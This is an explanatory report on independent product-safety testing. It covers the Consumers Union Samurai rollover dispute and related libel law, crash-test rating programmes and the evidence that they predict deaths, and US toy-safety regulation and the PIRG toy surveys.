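Suzuki's account of the Samurai test appears in The Auto Channel's *Court Rules Consumers Union Must Face Trial On Suzuki's Charges* (2002). Two professional drivers took the car through the course 37 times, at more than 50 miles per hour, without lifting its wheels. One of them gave it the highest possible rating. According to a former employee, the editorial director, Irwin Landau, then told a driver, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." The technical director, David Pittle, then drove the course himself. He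 made nine runs without tipping the car before he swerved hard enough to lift the right-hand wheels about eight inches, and the staff cheered.

Consumers Union then moved the cones to reproduce Pittle's path. The new course was the same length but had sharper turns, and the Samurai tipped up repeatedly on this "short course". In its July 1988 issue, the magazine rated the vehicle "Not Acceptable" and said it "rolls over too easily".

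Suzuki argued that Consumers Union had decided the result in advance. Staff had started work on a rollover story before driving the Samurai through the course, and Landau circulated a draft before they had finished testing the other SUVs. Pittle told reporters that the manoeuvre involved "very limited steering", but one of his own drivers later testified that it was "sudden and violent".

Consumers Union answered that it had good reason to examine the Samurai more closely. Its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) said that its test Samurai had already rolled onto its side in normal driving, and that several news organisations had reported the same tendency. The staff had also cheered when Pittle drove without tipping up. The original course was meant to find how fast a vehicle could swerve, while the short course showed whether a tall vehicle would slide or tip when pushed past its limits.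 InsideLegal (2017) quoted Consumers Union's president, Jim Guest, as saying that the other three SUVs "kept all four wheels on the ground" on the same course.

A tester looking for danger can reasonably make a test harder. Pittle was not a professional driver, and a frightened motorist might well steer more roughly than a professional. But Consumers Union changed the course after the Samurai had passed, so it needed strong evidence that the new course would not make almost any SUV tip up. The 1988 tests provided little. By Suzuki's count, the Samurai went through the short course 17 times and the Isuzu Trooper II only four. Even if the Trooper II completed all four runs without tipping up, the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 53% for its chance of tipping up on each run.

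Better evidence came later, when Consumers Union reported in *Jim Guest President, Consumer Reports Comments on 9th Circuit Opinion in Suzuki* (The Auto Channel, 2003) that it had tested 136 SUVs, minivans and pickups on the short course between 1988 and mid-2003 and judged only three "Not Acceptable". Those were the Samurai, the 1995-96 Isuzu Trooper (also sold as an Acura) and the 2001 Mitsubishi Montero Limited. Clearly, not every tall vehicle failed the course, but these results don't establish whether failing it predicted rollovers on the road.

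In September 1988 NHTSA refused a petition to recall the Suzuki Samurai, saying that the test procedures "do not have a scientific basis" and had no link to crash data. It added that probably any light utility vehicle would roll with the right driving. The agency had made much the same objection to General Motors' Corvair tests in 1972. Consumers Union's lawyers pointed out that more than 200 people had died in Samurai rollovers and that Suzuki had settled many lawsuits. Those deaths are a reason for concern, but without the death rate in similar SUVs they don't show whether the Samurai was more dangerous.

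Buyers reacted without waiting for the regulator. By Suzuki's figures, annual American sales fell from about 80,000 in 1987 to about 5,000 in 1989. Consumers Union also told its readers later that sales had "plummeted" after its report.

### What a maker has to prove

Suzuki sued in April 1996, after the magazine's 60th-anniversary issue repeated that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". To win, it had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Proving that the test was bad or the statement false was not enough.

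Consumers Union had already won a libel case under the actual malice standard. Its 1970 review of a Bose loudspeaker said that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and he did not believe the reviewer's claim that "about the room" meant this. He treated Bose as a public figure, found actual malice and awarded the company $115,296 (NZPA-Reuter, *Libel decision affirms freedom of press*). An appeals court reversed the decision.

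The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). It held that a company in Bose's position needs clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, and that appeals judges must examine the whole record themselves. The reviewer had chosen the wrong words and later tried to defend them, but this did not prove he knew they were wrong when the magazine printed them.

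Bose had not disputed that the actual-malice standard applied, so the Supreme Court never directly decided whether it covers every claim that a reviewer has disparaged a product, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press has explained. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting Suzuki, argued that carelessness should be enough for liability. Under that rule, a group could owe damages for an honest mistake in the laboratory. The actual-malice standard protects such mistakes, so a manufacturer can lose even if it is right that the test was flawed.

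In May 2000 a federal judge dismissed Suzuki's case without a trial. In June 2002 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it by two votes to one. The majority said a jury could reasonably find that Consumers Union had "sought to produce a predetermined result", and that the cost of a new building gave it a financial motive. The dissenting judge, Warren Ferguson, warned that this reasoning could make any flaw in a consumer group's test grounds for a lawsuit.

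The panel issued an amended opinion in May 2003, and the full court refused to rehear the case by 12 votes to 11, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Entitled to Jury Trial in Consumers Union Suit* (2003). Judge Alex Kozinski wrote the dissent for the 11. He argued that the magazine had openly described its methods, and that making such a publisher face a jury would be "the death of consumer ratings". The dissenters also defended the magazine's use of the word "easily". They said that even very unsafe vehicles roll over only in extreme manoeuvres, so no reader would think the Samurai rolled over unprompted.

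The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November 2003. By then, Consumers Union had spent more than $5 million on its defence without reaching a trial, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A smaller group might have had to give in. Testers of online platforms have since faced lawsuits too.

Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004, so no jury ever decided whether the test was fair. Consumers Union paid no money and made no retraction, but it said in a joint statement that it had never meant that the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving. Both sides claimed a limited victory, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004).

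### The Trooper verdict and the staged truck fire

Isuzu's case over the Trooper did reach a jury. In August 1996 Consumers Union announced that the 1995-96 model was also prone to tip up on the short course. It had used that course for eight years, so Isuzu could not say it was designed to make the Trooper fail. Isuzu instead challenged the test's repeatability, producing internal memos which showed that the frequency of tip-ups depended on the driver. The Washington Legal Foundation describes this evidence in its Suzuki brief. The judge let part of the claim go to trial, and in April 2000 the Los Angeles jury found some of the magazine's statements false but awarded Isuzu no damages.

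In November 1992 the television programme *Dateline NBC* reported on General Motors pickup trucks with fuel tanks mounted outside the frame, a design that critics blamed for deadly fires. It showed a car hitting the side of one of the trucks, which burst into flames. Viewers did not know that the people running the test had fixed small rocket motors under the truck to ignite any leaking fuel. General Motors found out and sued NBC in February 1993, and the network quickly apologised on air.

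The test setup caused the fire, and NBC hid this from its audience. The trucks may still have been dangerous, but the film was not evidence of how likely they were to burn. The Samurai tipped up because of how the drivers steered it, and the dispute was over whether they had steered it fairly. Testers drove the Trooper through an established course, which made the test fairer, but different drivers still got different results.

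### The government's rollover test

Consumers Union also asked NHTSA to develop a rollover test of its own, and the agency agreed in 1997. In May 2000 it proposed to rate vehicles from one to five stars, as it already did for crash protection. The ratings would use the *static stability factor*, which needs only two measurements, the distance T between the left and right wheels and the height h of the vehicle's centre of gravity:

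static stability factor = T / 2h

In a turn, the sideways force on a vehicle acts at its centre of gravity, at height h, and tries to tip it over. Its weight acts halfway between the left and right wheels, which are a distance T apart, and holds it down. A perfectly rigid vehicle starts to tip when its sideways acceleration, in g, exceeds T/(2h). If the wheels are 56 inches apart and the centre of gravity is 28 inches high, this ratio is 1.0. If the centre of gravity is only 20 inches high, the ratio is 1.4.

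Taken literally, the formula implies that most vehicles will slide before they tip on a flat road. The small cars in the Corvair report went out of control at about 0.6g, well below either figure. But real vehicles lean on their springs, and a swerve one way followed by a swerve back can tilt the body further than a steady turn would. The formula would also miss a suspension fault like the one Titus found in the Corvair. Consumers Union therefore wanted a test in which the vehicle was moving.

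In 2000 Congress held hearings on Firestone tyres that had failed on Ford Explorers, many of which had rolled over. That November President Clinton signed the TREAD Act, which required NHTSA to develop a driving test for rollover and publish the results. In February 2002 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that such tests were a necessary addition to the formula NHTSA used to rate rollover risk. The tests NHTSA proposed that October were similar to ones Consumers Union had suggested, according to the group's own account in The Auto Channel.

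Consumers Union's influence is easier to establish here than in most of its campaigns because NHTSA formally granted its petition. The agency's administrator, Ricardo Martinez, said at the time that the group had "focused the public's attention on rollover". But the driving test became law only after the Ford and Firestone deaths, much as the Elixir deaths had revived the stalled drug bill in 1938.

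In 2003 NHTSA adopted a manoeuvre called the fishhook, in which a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other at up to 50 miles per hour, and engineers check whether two wheels leave the ground. The fishhook kept the violent swerve of Consumers Union's short course but replaced the human driver, whose influence on the results had been Isuzu's main complaint. NHTSA rates only new models, so the Samurai, which Suzuki had stopped selling in the United States by 1995, never received a rating.

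## Crash-test ratings, 1978 to 2026

NHTSA began crashing new cars into a wall in 1978 and later added star ratings for rollover to the programme. The agency wanted buyers to be able to compare cars, so that makers would have a reason to do better than the law required. An insurers' institute, a group of European governments and motoring clubs, and a charity later set up their own ratings. The evidence for these ratings is unusually good because researchers can compare the scores with deaths in real crashes.

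### From a crash to a star

A 1972 law required NHTSA to give car buyers safety information. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the resulting New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in *Reliability and Validity of DOT Crash Tests* (1995). The government crashed cars at 30 mph to test compliance with the law and at 35 mph for NCAP. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the NCAP crash had (35/30)² = 1.36 times the energy. NCAP has no pass mark, and a bad score did not take a car off the market, but it usually led NHTSA to run the compliance test on the same model.

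Joan Claybrook, who had worked for Nader, was running the agency when it announced the first results in early 1979. The announcement compared American and Japanese cars of similar size. According to a first-hand account published by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety partnership, the Japanese cars had done badly, and company officials came with statements about how they were upgrading them.

In the frontal test that GAO reviewed, a car carrying two belted dummies, each the size of an average man, hits a rigid wall with the full width of its front. Sensors record the forces on each dummy's head, chest and thighs. Engineers turn the head readings into a *head injury criterion* (HIC):

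HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average head acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

The formula takes acceleration in g and time in seconds, and uses the stretch of up to 36 milliseconds that gives the highest score. An average of 60g for 36 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 1,000, which is the legal limit and corresponds to about a one-in-six chance of a serious skull injury. Because acceleration is raised to the power of 2.5, doubling it nearly triples the score even if the blow lasts half as long. The limit for the chest is 60g, a level associated with four or more broken ribs.

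At first NHTSA published the raw numbers, which critics said left buyers confused. In December 1993 it switched to stars, using formulas that convert the readings into a probability of serious injury:

P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

P(either) = P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest)

A car got five stars if the combined risk of head or chest injury was 10% or less, four up to 20%, three up to 35%, two up to 45% and one above that. A car with readings exactly at the legal limits had a head risk of 18% and a chest risk of 20%, which combined to 34%, so it barely earned three stars. Stars can be compared only between cars of similar weight, because hitting a wall is like hitting a car of the same weight.

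GAO doubted that one crash per model was enough to rank cars. When NHTSA crashed 12 Chevrolet Citations built one after another, the head-injury scores varied widely. GAO also compared NCAP's results with makers' own tests, which followed essentially the same procedure. Using the maker's result would have changed the car's rating by one star in 32% of comparisons and by two or more in 8%. A four-star car might have received anywhere from two to five stars in another test. More tests per model would narrow that range, but each one destroys a new car.

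### Who runs the ratings

Other programmes added *offset* tests, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. Less of the structure absorbs the crash, so the cabin is more likely to collapse. A full-width crash stops the car more abruptly and is a harder test of the belts and airbags.

| Programme | Who runs it | Who pays | Frontal test | Advocacy tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NCAP | NHTSA | Taxpayers | 35 mph, full width | No, it belongs to a regulator |
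| IIHS | An institute set up by insurers | Car insurers | 40 mph, 40% or 25% of the width | Borderline |
| Euro NCAP | Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups | Its members, and makers that sponsor tests of their own cars | 40 mph, 40% of the width in the original version | Partly |
| Global NCAP | A British charity | Road-safety funds, the World Bank and a consumer-testing body | 40 mph, 40% of the width | Yes |

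Global NCAP fits the definition best, since it chooses cars, tests them and campaigns for governments to adopt crash standards. Euro NCAP also pushes carmakers to exceed legal requirements, but its members include governments that write those requirements. Government membership gives its results more authority than a private group's would have, and makes it a poor example of what campaigners can achieve alone.

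Euro NCAP originally awarded up to 16 points for the frontal crash and 18 for a side crash, with a new star every eight points. IIHS grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. For its frontal grades, engineers combine the dummy's readings with how far the crash pushed metal into the cabin and how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement.

### The impossible fourth star

Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta did best, with three stars out of four, and the Rover 100 got one, according to The AA, the British motoring organisation. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* reports that the Rover had a driver's airbag, but the dummy's head missed it and struck the front pillar. Rover withdrew the car within months because the results put off so many buyers. The Rover 100 was an update of a 1980 design, so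 the test may only have hastened its withdrawal.

Carmakers attacked the Euro NCAP tests, saying that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass and that no car could ever earn four stars (The AA, *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP*, 2017). Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later. The S40 had been on sale since the mid-1990s, which suggests that carmakers could already meet the standard when they called it impossible.

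Euro NCAP then added a fifth star, which the Renault Laguna earned in June 2001. According to the European Commission, the Renault Modus earned five stars in November 2004, although some people had suggested that the smallest cars never could. Euro NCAP's *The Year in Numbers* (2020) reports that about 75% of the 55 cars tested in 2019 got five stars.

A score does little to help buyers choose between cars if most cars get it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) credited the American ratings with making companies compete on safety, but complained of "starflation" and called for an overhaul. Euro NCAP has responded to this problem by repeatedly raising its requirements, so a five-star car from 2019 had to do much more than one from 2001, such as avoid some crashes. This keeps pressure on carmakers, but it also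 means stars from different years are not comparable.

Some evidence suggests that top grades conceal real differences between cars. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* examined the measurements behind IIHS's side ratings. At least three-quarters of the cars were in the "good" range on most of these measurements, yet the measurements were still associated with drivers' risk of death. In 2021, IIHS introduced a tougher side test with a heavier, faster barrier that carries about 80% more energy.

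### Zero stars in India

In January 2014 Global NCAP published crash tests of five small cars that made up about a fifth of new car sales in India. They were the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo. All five got zero stars for adult protection. Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India's Cars Are Unsafe* explains that the charity tested the cheapest version of each model, and none had airbags as standard.

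Testing the cheapest versions made bad results more likely, but Indian families were buying those versions. The choice also does not explain all the results, because the structures of the Alto, Nano and i10 collapsed so far that airbags would not have been effective. The Figo and Polo held their shape, so airbags would have helped a good deal. At the time of the tests, Volkswagen stopped selling the Polo without airbags in India and asked Global NCAP to test one with two airbags, which got four stars.

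Global NCAP also judged the cars against the United Nations' minimum standard, which uses a crash at 56 km/h instead of 64. The faster crash has about 31% more energy. The Figo got no stars at 64 km/h but met the UN standard, though only because the dummy's head narrowly missed the steering wheel.

Lok Sabha's *Safety Standards for Small Cars* (2014) records that within weeks two members of the Indian parliament asked a minister whether India's crash tests were far below international standards. Their question named the five cars. The cars on sale were slower to improve. In 2016 Global NCAP tested five more Indian models, including three versions of the Renault Kwid, one of them with an airbag, and again gave every one zero stars.

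India began requiring new models to pass frontal offset and side crash tests in October 2017, and extended the rule to all new cars two years later. In October 2023 the government started its own star-rating program, Bharat NCAP, which tests cars at 64 km/h, the same speed Global NCAP uses. The program is voluntary, so carmakers can choose not to enter cars that would score badly.

Global NCAP's influence is clearest in the case of the Polo, since Volkswagen changed what it sold and had the new version tested at once. Its influence on the crash rules is harder to establish, because the United Nations' road-safety plan already recommended the frontal test and Indian factories were already building cars for export that met it. Those exports probably made the rule easier to pass, since makers could hardly say that they didn't know how to comply. Global NCAP's tests probably made the gap between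 export and domestic cars embarrassing enough to act on.

### Do people in better-rated cars survive more often?

Comparing death rates alone would be misleading because they depend partly on vehicle size and on who is driving. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high among small cars* gives 82 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years for the smallest cars and 15 for very large SUVs. A sports car may protect its occupants well but still have a high death rate because young men drive it dangerously.

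Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided much of this problem by studying cars that had hit each other. Once two cars collide head-on, which driver was reckless has little effect on who dies. Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, found 396 such collisions in which both drivers wore belts, at least one died, and both cars matched models that NCAP had tested. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to calculate how many deaths to expect.

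In 125 of the collisions, one car had a chest reading above 56g in its NCAP test and the other did not. Among drivers of the cars with high readings, 80 died where Kahane expected 68.2. In the other cars, 74 died where he expected 77.6. The reduction in risk is

1 − (74/80) / (77.6/68.2) = 19%

Other ways of separating good cars from poor ones gave reductions of 14% to 26%. The highest figure is probably slightly too high, because it came from a score whose weights Kahane had fitted to the same collisions.

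Kahane found that the force on the dummy's thighs predicted deaths about as well as the chest reading did, although leg injuries alone rarely kill. He suggested this was because well-designed cars tend to do well on every measure. If so, thigh force is mainly a sign of good design, and a carmaker that only padded the dashboard at knee height could improve the score without saving many lives.

GAO used deaths per registered vehicle and reached a more cautious conclusion. When it sorted cars into fifths by NCAP results, the worst fifth had a clearly higher death rate in frontal crashes, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kahane's "poor" group was also roughly the worst fifth. NCAP could identify bad cars, but there was little evidence that the best cars were much safer than average ones.

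*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) also used data on two-car crashes, in this case from Sweden. Lie and Tingvall divided the number of drivers badly hurt or killed in the rated cars by the number in the cars they collided with. The ratio was 0.92 (135 / 146) for two-star cars and 0.61 (127 / 208) for three-star cars. They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than two-star or unrated cars, but found no difference in minor injuries.

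Some of that advantage came from weight, since the three-star cars were on average 190 kg heavier than the two-star cars. Adjusted for weight, the ratios are 0.89 for two stars, 0.75 for three and 0.70 for four. The three-star cars were therefore about 16% safer than the two-star cars, and the four-star cars about 21% safer, though the four-star figure is based on only 59 crashes.

Later studies used more crashes. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (2019), by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, used about 200,000 two-car crashes in Sweden. For IIHS's ratings, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) covered the 40% offset test. Teoh and Lund's *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* covered the side test, and IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program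 delivers real-world benefits* (2023) covered a newer test in which only 25% of the car's width hits the barrier.

| Study | Crashes counted | Ratings compared | Lower risk of death for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahane | Head-on, both drivers belted | Good and poor US NCAP scores | 20–25% |
| Kullgren and colleagues | Two-car crashes, any occupant | Five and two Euro NCAP stars | 40% (± 16) |
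| *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* | Head-on, both cars rated | Good and poor, 40% offset | 74% lower odds (28–91%) |
| Teoh and Lund | Hits on the driver's side | Good and poor, side test | 70% |
| IIHS | All frontal crashes | Good and poor, 25% offset | 12% |

The side-test result is the most impressive. Teoh and Lund included only cars with side airbags as standard, so the airbags alone cannot explain the difference. Adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight barely changed the difference. The strength of the car's side mattered most.

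The 12% looks small partly because federal records do not show which frontal crashes hit only the corner of the car. IIHS had earlier estimated that such crashes were about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or badly hurt drivers of cars with good 40% offset ratings. If they also caused a quarter of the deaths, and the whole benefit came from them, the good-rated cars would have cut the risk of death in these crashes by about half, which is plausible but which nobody has measured.

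Most of these researchers worked for the organisation whose test they were checking, or for one of its backers. GAO, which had no rating to defend, found the weakest relationship, but it also studied the oldest cars and only one type of crash. The later results agree across two continents and several methods, so it is fair to conclude that better ratings go with fewer deaths, at least for large groups of cars. Kahane warns against drawing the same conclusion from the score of any one model, as do Lie and Tingvall.

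### Stronger on the driver's side

IIHS introduced the 25% test, called *small overlap*, in 2012. By then nearly every car got a good rating in the 40% test, but people were still dying in crashes where the corner of a car struck a tree, a pole or another vehicle. These crashes miss the car's main front beams. About 10% of the first cars tested were rated good, and 40% poor. Over the next four years 13 makers changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

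IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver. In 2016 it crashed seven small SUVs on the other side. All of them had a good rating for the driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the grades the passenger's side would have received:

| Model | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
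| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the passenger-side test, the barrier pushed metal up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Some of the other lower grades did not show a clearly weaker structure. The difference between the CR-V's two sides was no larger than might appear between two tests of the same side, and the Encore lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. That leaves four of the seven vehicles with a clearly weaker structure on the passenger's side.

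With the bumper covers off, the RAV4 and Rogue were visibly different from left to right. Engineers could not have found the other two, the Forester and CX-5, by looking, because both sides looked the same. Their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal near the driver.

Automakers that improved the driver's side first were designing to the test, but IIHS had encouraged this. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the institute had told them to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more models sooner. Later death rates suggest that drivers did get better protection. Front-seat passengers were left with less protection than drivers, and more than 1,600 of them died in frontal crashes in 2014.

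IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and CR-V on the passenger's side in the older 40% overlap test, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car, so makers selling worldwide had to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so makers did not face the same pressure to strengthen both sides for it. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that makers built lopsided cars because of what the testers measured, not because of an engineering difficulty.

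IIHS began rating the passenger's side in October 2017. The first midsize cars it tested had no serious structural weakness there, The Truth About Cars reported in *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Ford had reinforced only the driver's side of its Escape for the 2017 model year, and the car got a poor rating on the passenger's side, according to the same site's *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). IIHS made a good or acceptable passenger rating a condition of its top award for 2018. By 2023, virtually every car it tested was rated good on both sides.

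Makers had similarly improved belts and airbags in the front, where the dummies sat, while protection in the back seat lagged. In 2022 IIHS added a rear-seat dummy to its 40% test. Other programmes have also moved beyond the crash itself. In 2026 Euro NCAP adopted four rating categories covering safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash, so its stars now depend partly on driver-assistance software.

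### What made the ratings work

Four conditions helped, and the car programmes met some of them better than others.

- **An agreed harm.** Makers disputed how severe the tests should be, but nobody disputed that a crushed skull was bad or that a car should prevent it.
- **A physical measure.** A dummy records force in units that the maker's engineers also use. They can run the crash themselves and see which part gave way. Suzuki and Isuzu could argue about how a driver had turned the wheel, but a car running into a barrier has no driver to blame.
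- **Repeatable tests.** This was the weakest of the four in the early years, as the Citations showed. One crash was enough to expose a collapsing cabin, but not to separate two decent cars.
- **Crash data to check against.** Police and governments record deaths on the road whatever the ratings say, so a test that measured the wrong thing would eventually be found out.

The testers also had to change a test once carmakers learned to pass it. IIHS took five years to add the passenger's side to its small-overlap ratings, which was quick enough because car designs stay on sale for years.

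Crash data take even longer. In 2023, 11 years after the small-overlap test began, IIHS published evidence that the ratings predicted deaths. Until then, buyers and carmakers had to rely on the engineering argument and the record of earlier tests. A similar study of a product that changes every few months would appear long after its maker had replaced the version studied.

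## Toys, cribs, car seats and connected dolls, 1986 to 2026

The US government publishes star ratings for cars but not for toys, cribs or dressers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, can set standards, ban products and arrange recalls, but many products go on sale without any government test. Advocacy groups have tested products for dangers the commission missed, and have named the manufacturers when the commission could not.

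### How the commission works

The commission covers more than 15,000 kinds of product, and by 2007 it had fewer than 400 employees, down from almost 1,000 in the early 1980s, according to a committee report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2007). Since 1981 the law has required it to rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own if the voluntary standard would reduce the danger enough and most manufacturers are likely to follow it. Committees that include manufacturers write these standards, usually through ASTM International.

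A voluntary standard can be quick but weak. In September 2011 the commission threatened to regulate cadmium, a toxic metal, in children's jewellery unless the industry improved its standard within three months. An ASTM committee approved a new standard in less than two months. According to figures in *Trouble in Toyland* (Hossain and Rae, 2011), that standard allowed four times as much cadmium to dissolve out of a piece of jewellery as Minnesota and Illinois did.

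Recalls are nearly always voluntary too, because forcing one can mean a long legal fight. *Testimony of Edmund Mierzwinski* (2007) gives the example of Magnetix, a building set with small, powerful magnets. A 21-month-old boy died in November 2005 after magnets pinched his intestine. The maker did not recall the sets in shops, but offered a replacement to customers who were "uncomfortable having the product in your home". It had sold about four million sets and received about 13,000 requests.

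Section 6(b) of the commission's founding law limits what it can tell the public. Under the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, the commission must normally send a company a summary and wait at least 15 days for comments before releasing information that identifies it as a product's maker. The commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. If the commission decides to publish over the company's objection, it must usually wait five more days, during which the company can ask a court to block the release. In practice, the first stage alone takes 30 to 60 days for public records requests, according to CPSC's *CPSA Section 6(b) Fact Sheet*.

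The rule is stricter for hazards that companies report themselves. The commission can't release those reports unless it has filed a complaint, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's consent or formally found that public safety requires it. Most of these restrictions don't apply when the commission has good reason to believe that a product breaks a mandatory rule. Section 6(b) therefore restricts the commission most when a product is dangerous but breaks no mandatory rule.

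The law firm Mintz defends the arrangement in *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), arguing that companies report hazards more readily if they don't fear misleading publicity. This is plausible, but the law requires them to report anyway, and even with secrecy, not every company did so promptly. Hossain and Rae describe a toy company, Henry Gordy, that knew by spring 2006 that a child had choked to death on one of its toy darts. It didn't tell the commission about the hazard until May 2009, after two more deaths, and even then it left out the first death.

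The Consumer Product Safety Commission can publish information over a company's objection, but the delay and the threat of a lawsuit give companies a good deal of power. Critics sometimes exaggerate this restriction. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Submits Comments to U.S. CPSC on Section 6b* (2023) points out that the FDA needs no company's permission to name it in an alert, which implies that the commission does. These constraints don't apply to private groups, which can name a toy on the day they test it.

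### What the toy survey can find

The Public Interest Research Groups (PIRGs) are non-profit campaign groups based in individual states. In 1986 they began an annual toy survey, now called *Trouble in Toyland*. Each autumn their researchers study recent recalls to see which hazards are common, look for those hazards in toy shops, malls and dollar stores, and publish a list of dangerous toys before Christmas.

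The PIRGs' cheapest test uses a cylinder 1.25 inches wide and up to 2.25 inches deep, about the size of a small child's throat. Since 1979 the commission has banned toys for children under three if the toy, or any piece that comes off in rough use, fits inside. *Trouble in Toyland* (Johnson, 2004) lists a drum set, labelled for two-year-olds, with wristband bells that came off and fitted in the cylinder. The PIRGs simulated rough use less exactly than the government did. In 2011, if a toy broke easily, their researchers assumed that it might fail the official test.

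Toys that pass the cylinder test can still be dangerous. The plastic nails in a Playskool tool bench were three inches long and passed, but two young children suffocated when nails lodged in their throats. After the 2006 recall, the PIRGs also listed toys that barely passed and asked the commission for a larger test cylinder.

For chemicals, the PIRGs sent toys to an outside laboratory, at least in later years. Johnson had relied on the ingredients printed on the packaging. Hossain and Rae used these tests in 2011:

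| Hazard | Test | Threshold | Toys over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Laboratory measurement of total lead | 300 parts per million (ppm), the legal limit for existing stock | 2 |
| Lead | Same | 100 ppm, the limit for newly made toys | 1 more |
| Lead | Same | 40 ppm, recommended by paediatricians | 4 more |
| Phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) | Laboratory measurement | 1,000 ppm of any restricted phthalate | 2 |
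| Cadmium in toy jewellery | Laboratory measurement | The voluntary standard | None |
| Noise | Sound meter | 85 decibels, or 65 for toys held to the ear | 3 |

The survey can show that a dangerous toy is on sale, but not how common such toys are. Hossain and Rae gave no total for the toys they tested, so two toys over the lead limit might have been two out of ten or two out of 200. They called their list a "small sampling", and both they and Johnson wrote that most toys were safe or properly labelled. The focus on choking also leaves out most injuries. In 2003 scooters and other riding toys caused 34% of toy injuries, more than any other category.

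One of the two phthalate results is doubtful. Hossain and Rae reported 42,000 ppm of a phthalate called DIBP and wrote that this exceeded the 2008 federal limits. Those limits covered six other phthalates, and the commission did not propose restricting DIBP until 2014. Either the report named the wrong chemical or the toy did not exceed those limits.

By 2002, the commission had told the PIRGs of 105 recalls and other actions prompted by their reports, or about six a year. This is the PIRGs' best evidence that they influenced individual products. Later totals are less reliable, partly because the commission stopped answering their requests for details. It once told them that it had recalled two toys on their 2006 list for breaking the small-parts rule, but it did not say which two, even though the PIRGs had already published the names of every toy on the list.

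The PIRGs' influence on the law was greatest in the early 1990s. Makers had been labelling toys with small parts "ages three and up", which many parents took as a guide to a child's ability instead of a warning about choking. In 1992 the Connecticut PIRG and other campaigners won a state law requiring explicit warnings. Toy makers sued and lost. According to U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *30 Years of “Trouble in Toyland,” 30 Years of Safety Improvements*, this led the industry to negotiate, and in 1994 Congress passed the Child Safety Protection Act. The act required similar warnings nationally and raised the minimum size of balls for children under three from 1.25 to 1.75 inches. This account is the PIRGs' own, but the order of events supports it, and there was no sudden scandal that could explain the act instead.

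### The 2007 recalls and the 2008 Act

The next major law, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of August 2008, followed a scandal. From June to September 2007, the commission had recalled more than four million toys and pieces of children's jewellery because of lead, including Thomas the Tank Engine trains and toys by Mattel, the largest American toy maker. The act lowered the lead limits, restricted phthalates, made the voluntary toy standard mandatory and required independent laboratories to test children's products.

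Arizona PIRG's *Congress Takes Action After Recall of 25 Million Unsafe Toys in 2007* said the Senate bill was based on the group's own three-part platform. But the national PIRG's 2009 survey, *Trouble in Toyland*, said Congress had responded to an "unprecedented wave of recalls".

The House report supports part of each claim. A subcommittee chairman had announced in January 2007 that product safety would be a priority. The PIRGs and Consumers Union were the only witnesses at a hearing on four children's safety bills on 6 June, before most of the summer's recalls. The recalls therefore didn't start the process, but the committee wrote that its attention to children's products "accelerated" after them. In December it approved the bill by 51 votes to none.

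Publicity may have mattered more than the number of recalls. In August 2007 officials were still saying they had recalled fewer toys than the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers, Wal-Mart vow action amid recalls* (2007), but parents now recognised the names involved. Lead in cheap jewellery had already prompted recalls of more than 170 million items over several years and killed a four-year-old who swallowed a charm, but had not produced a law.

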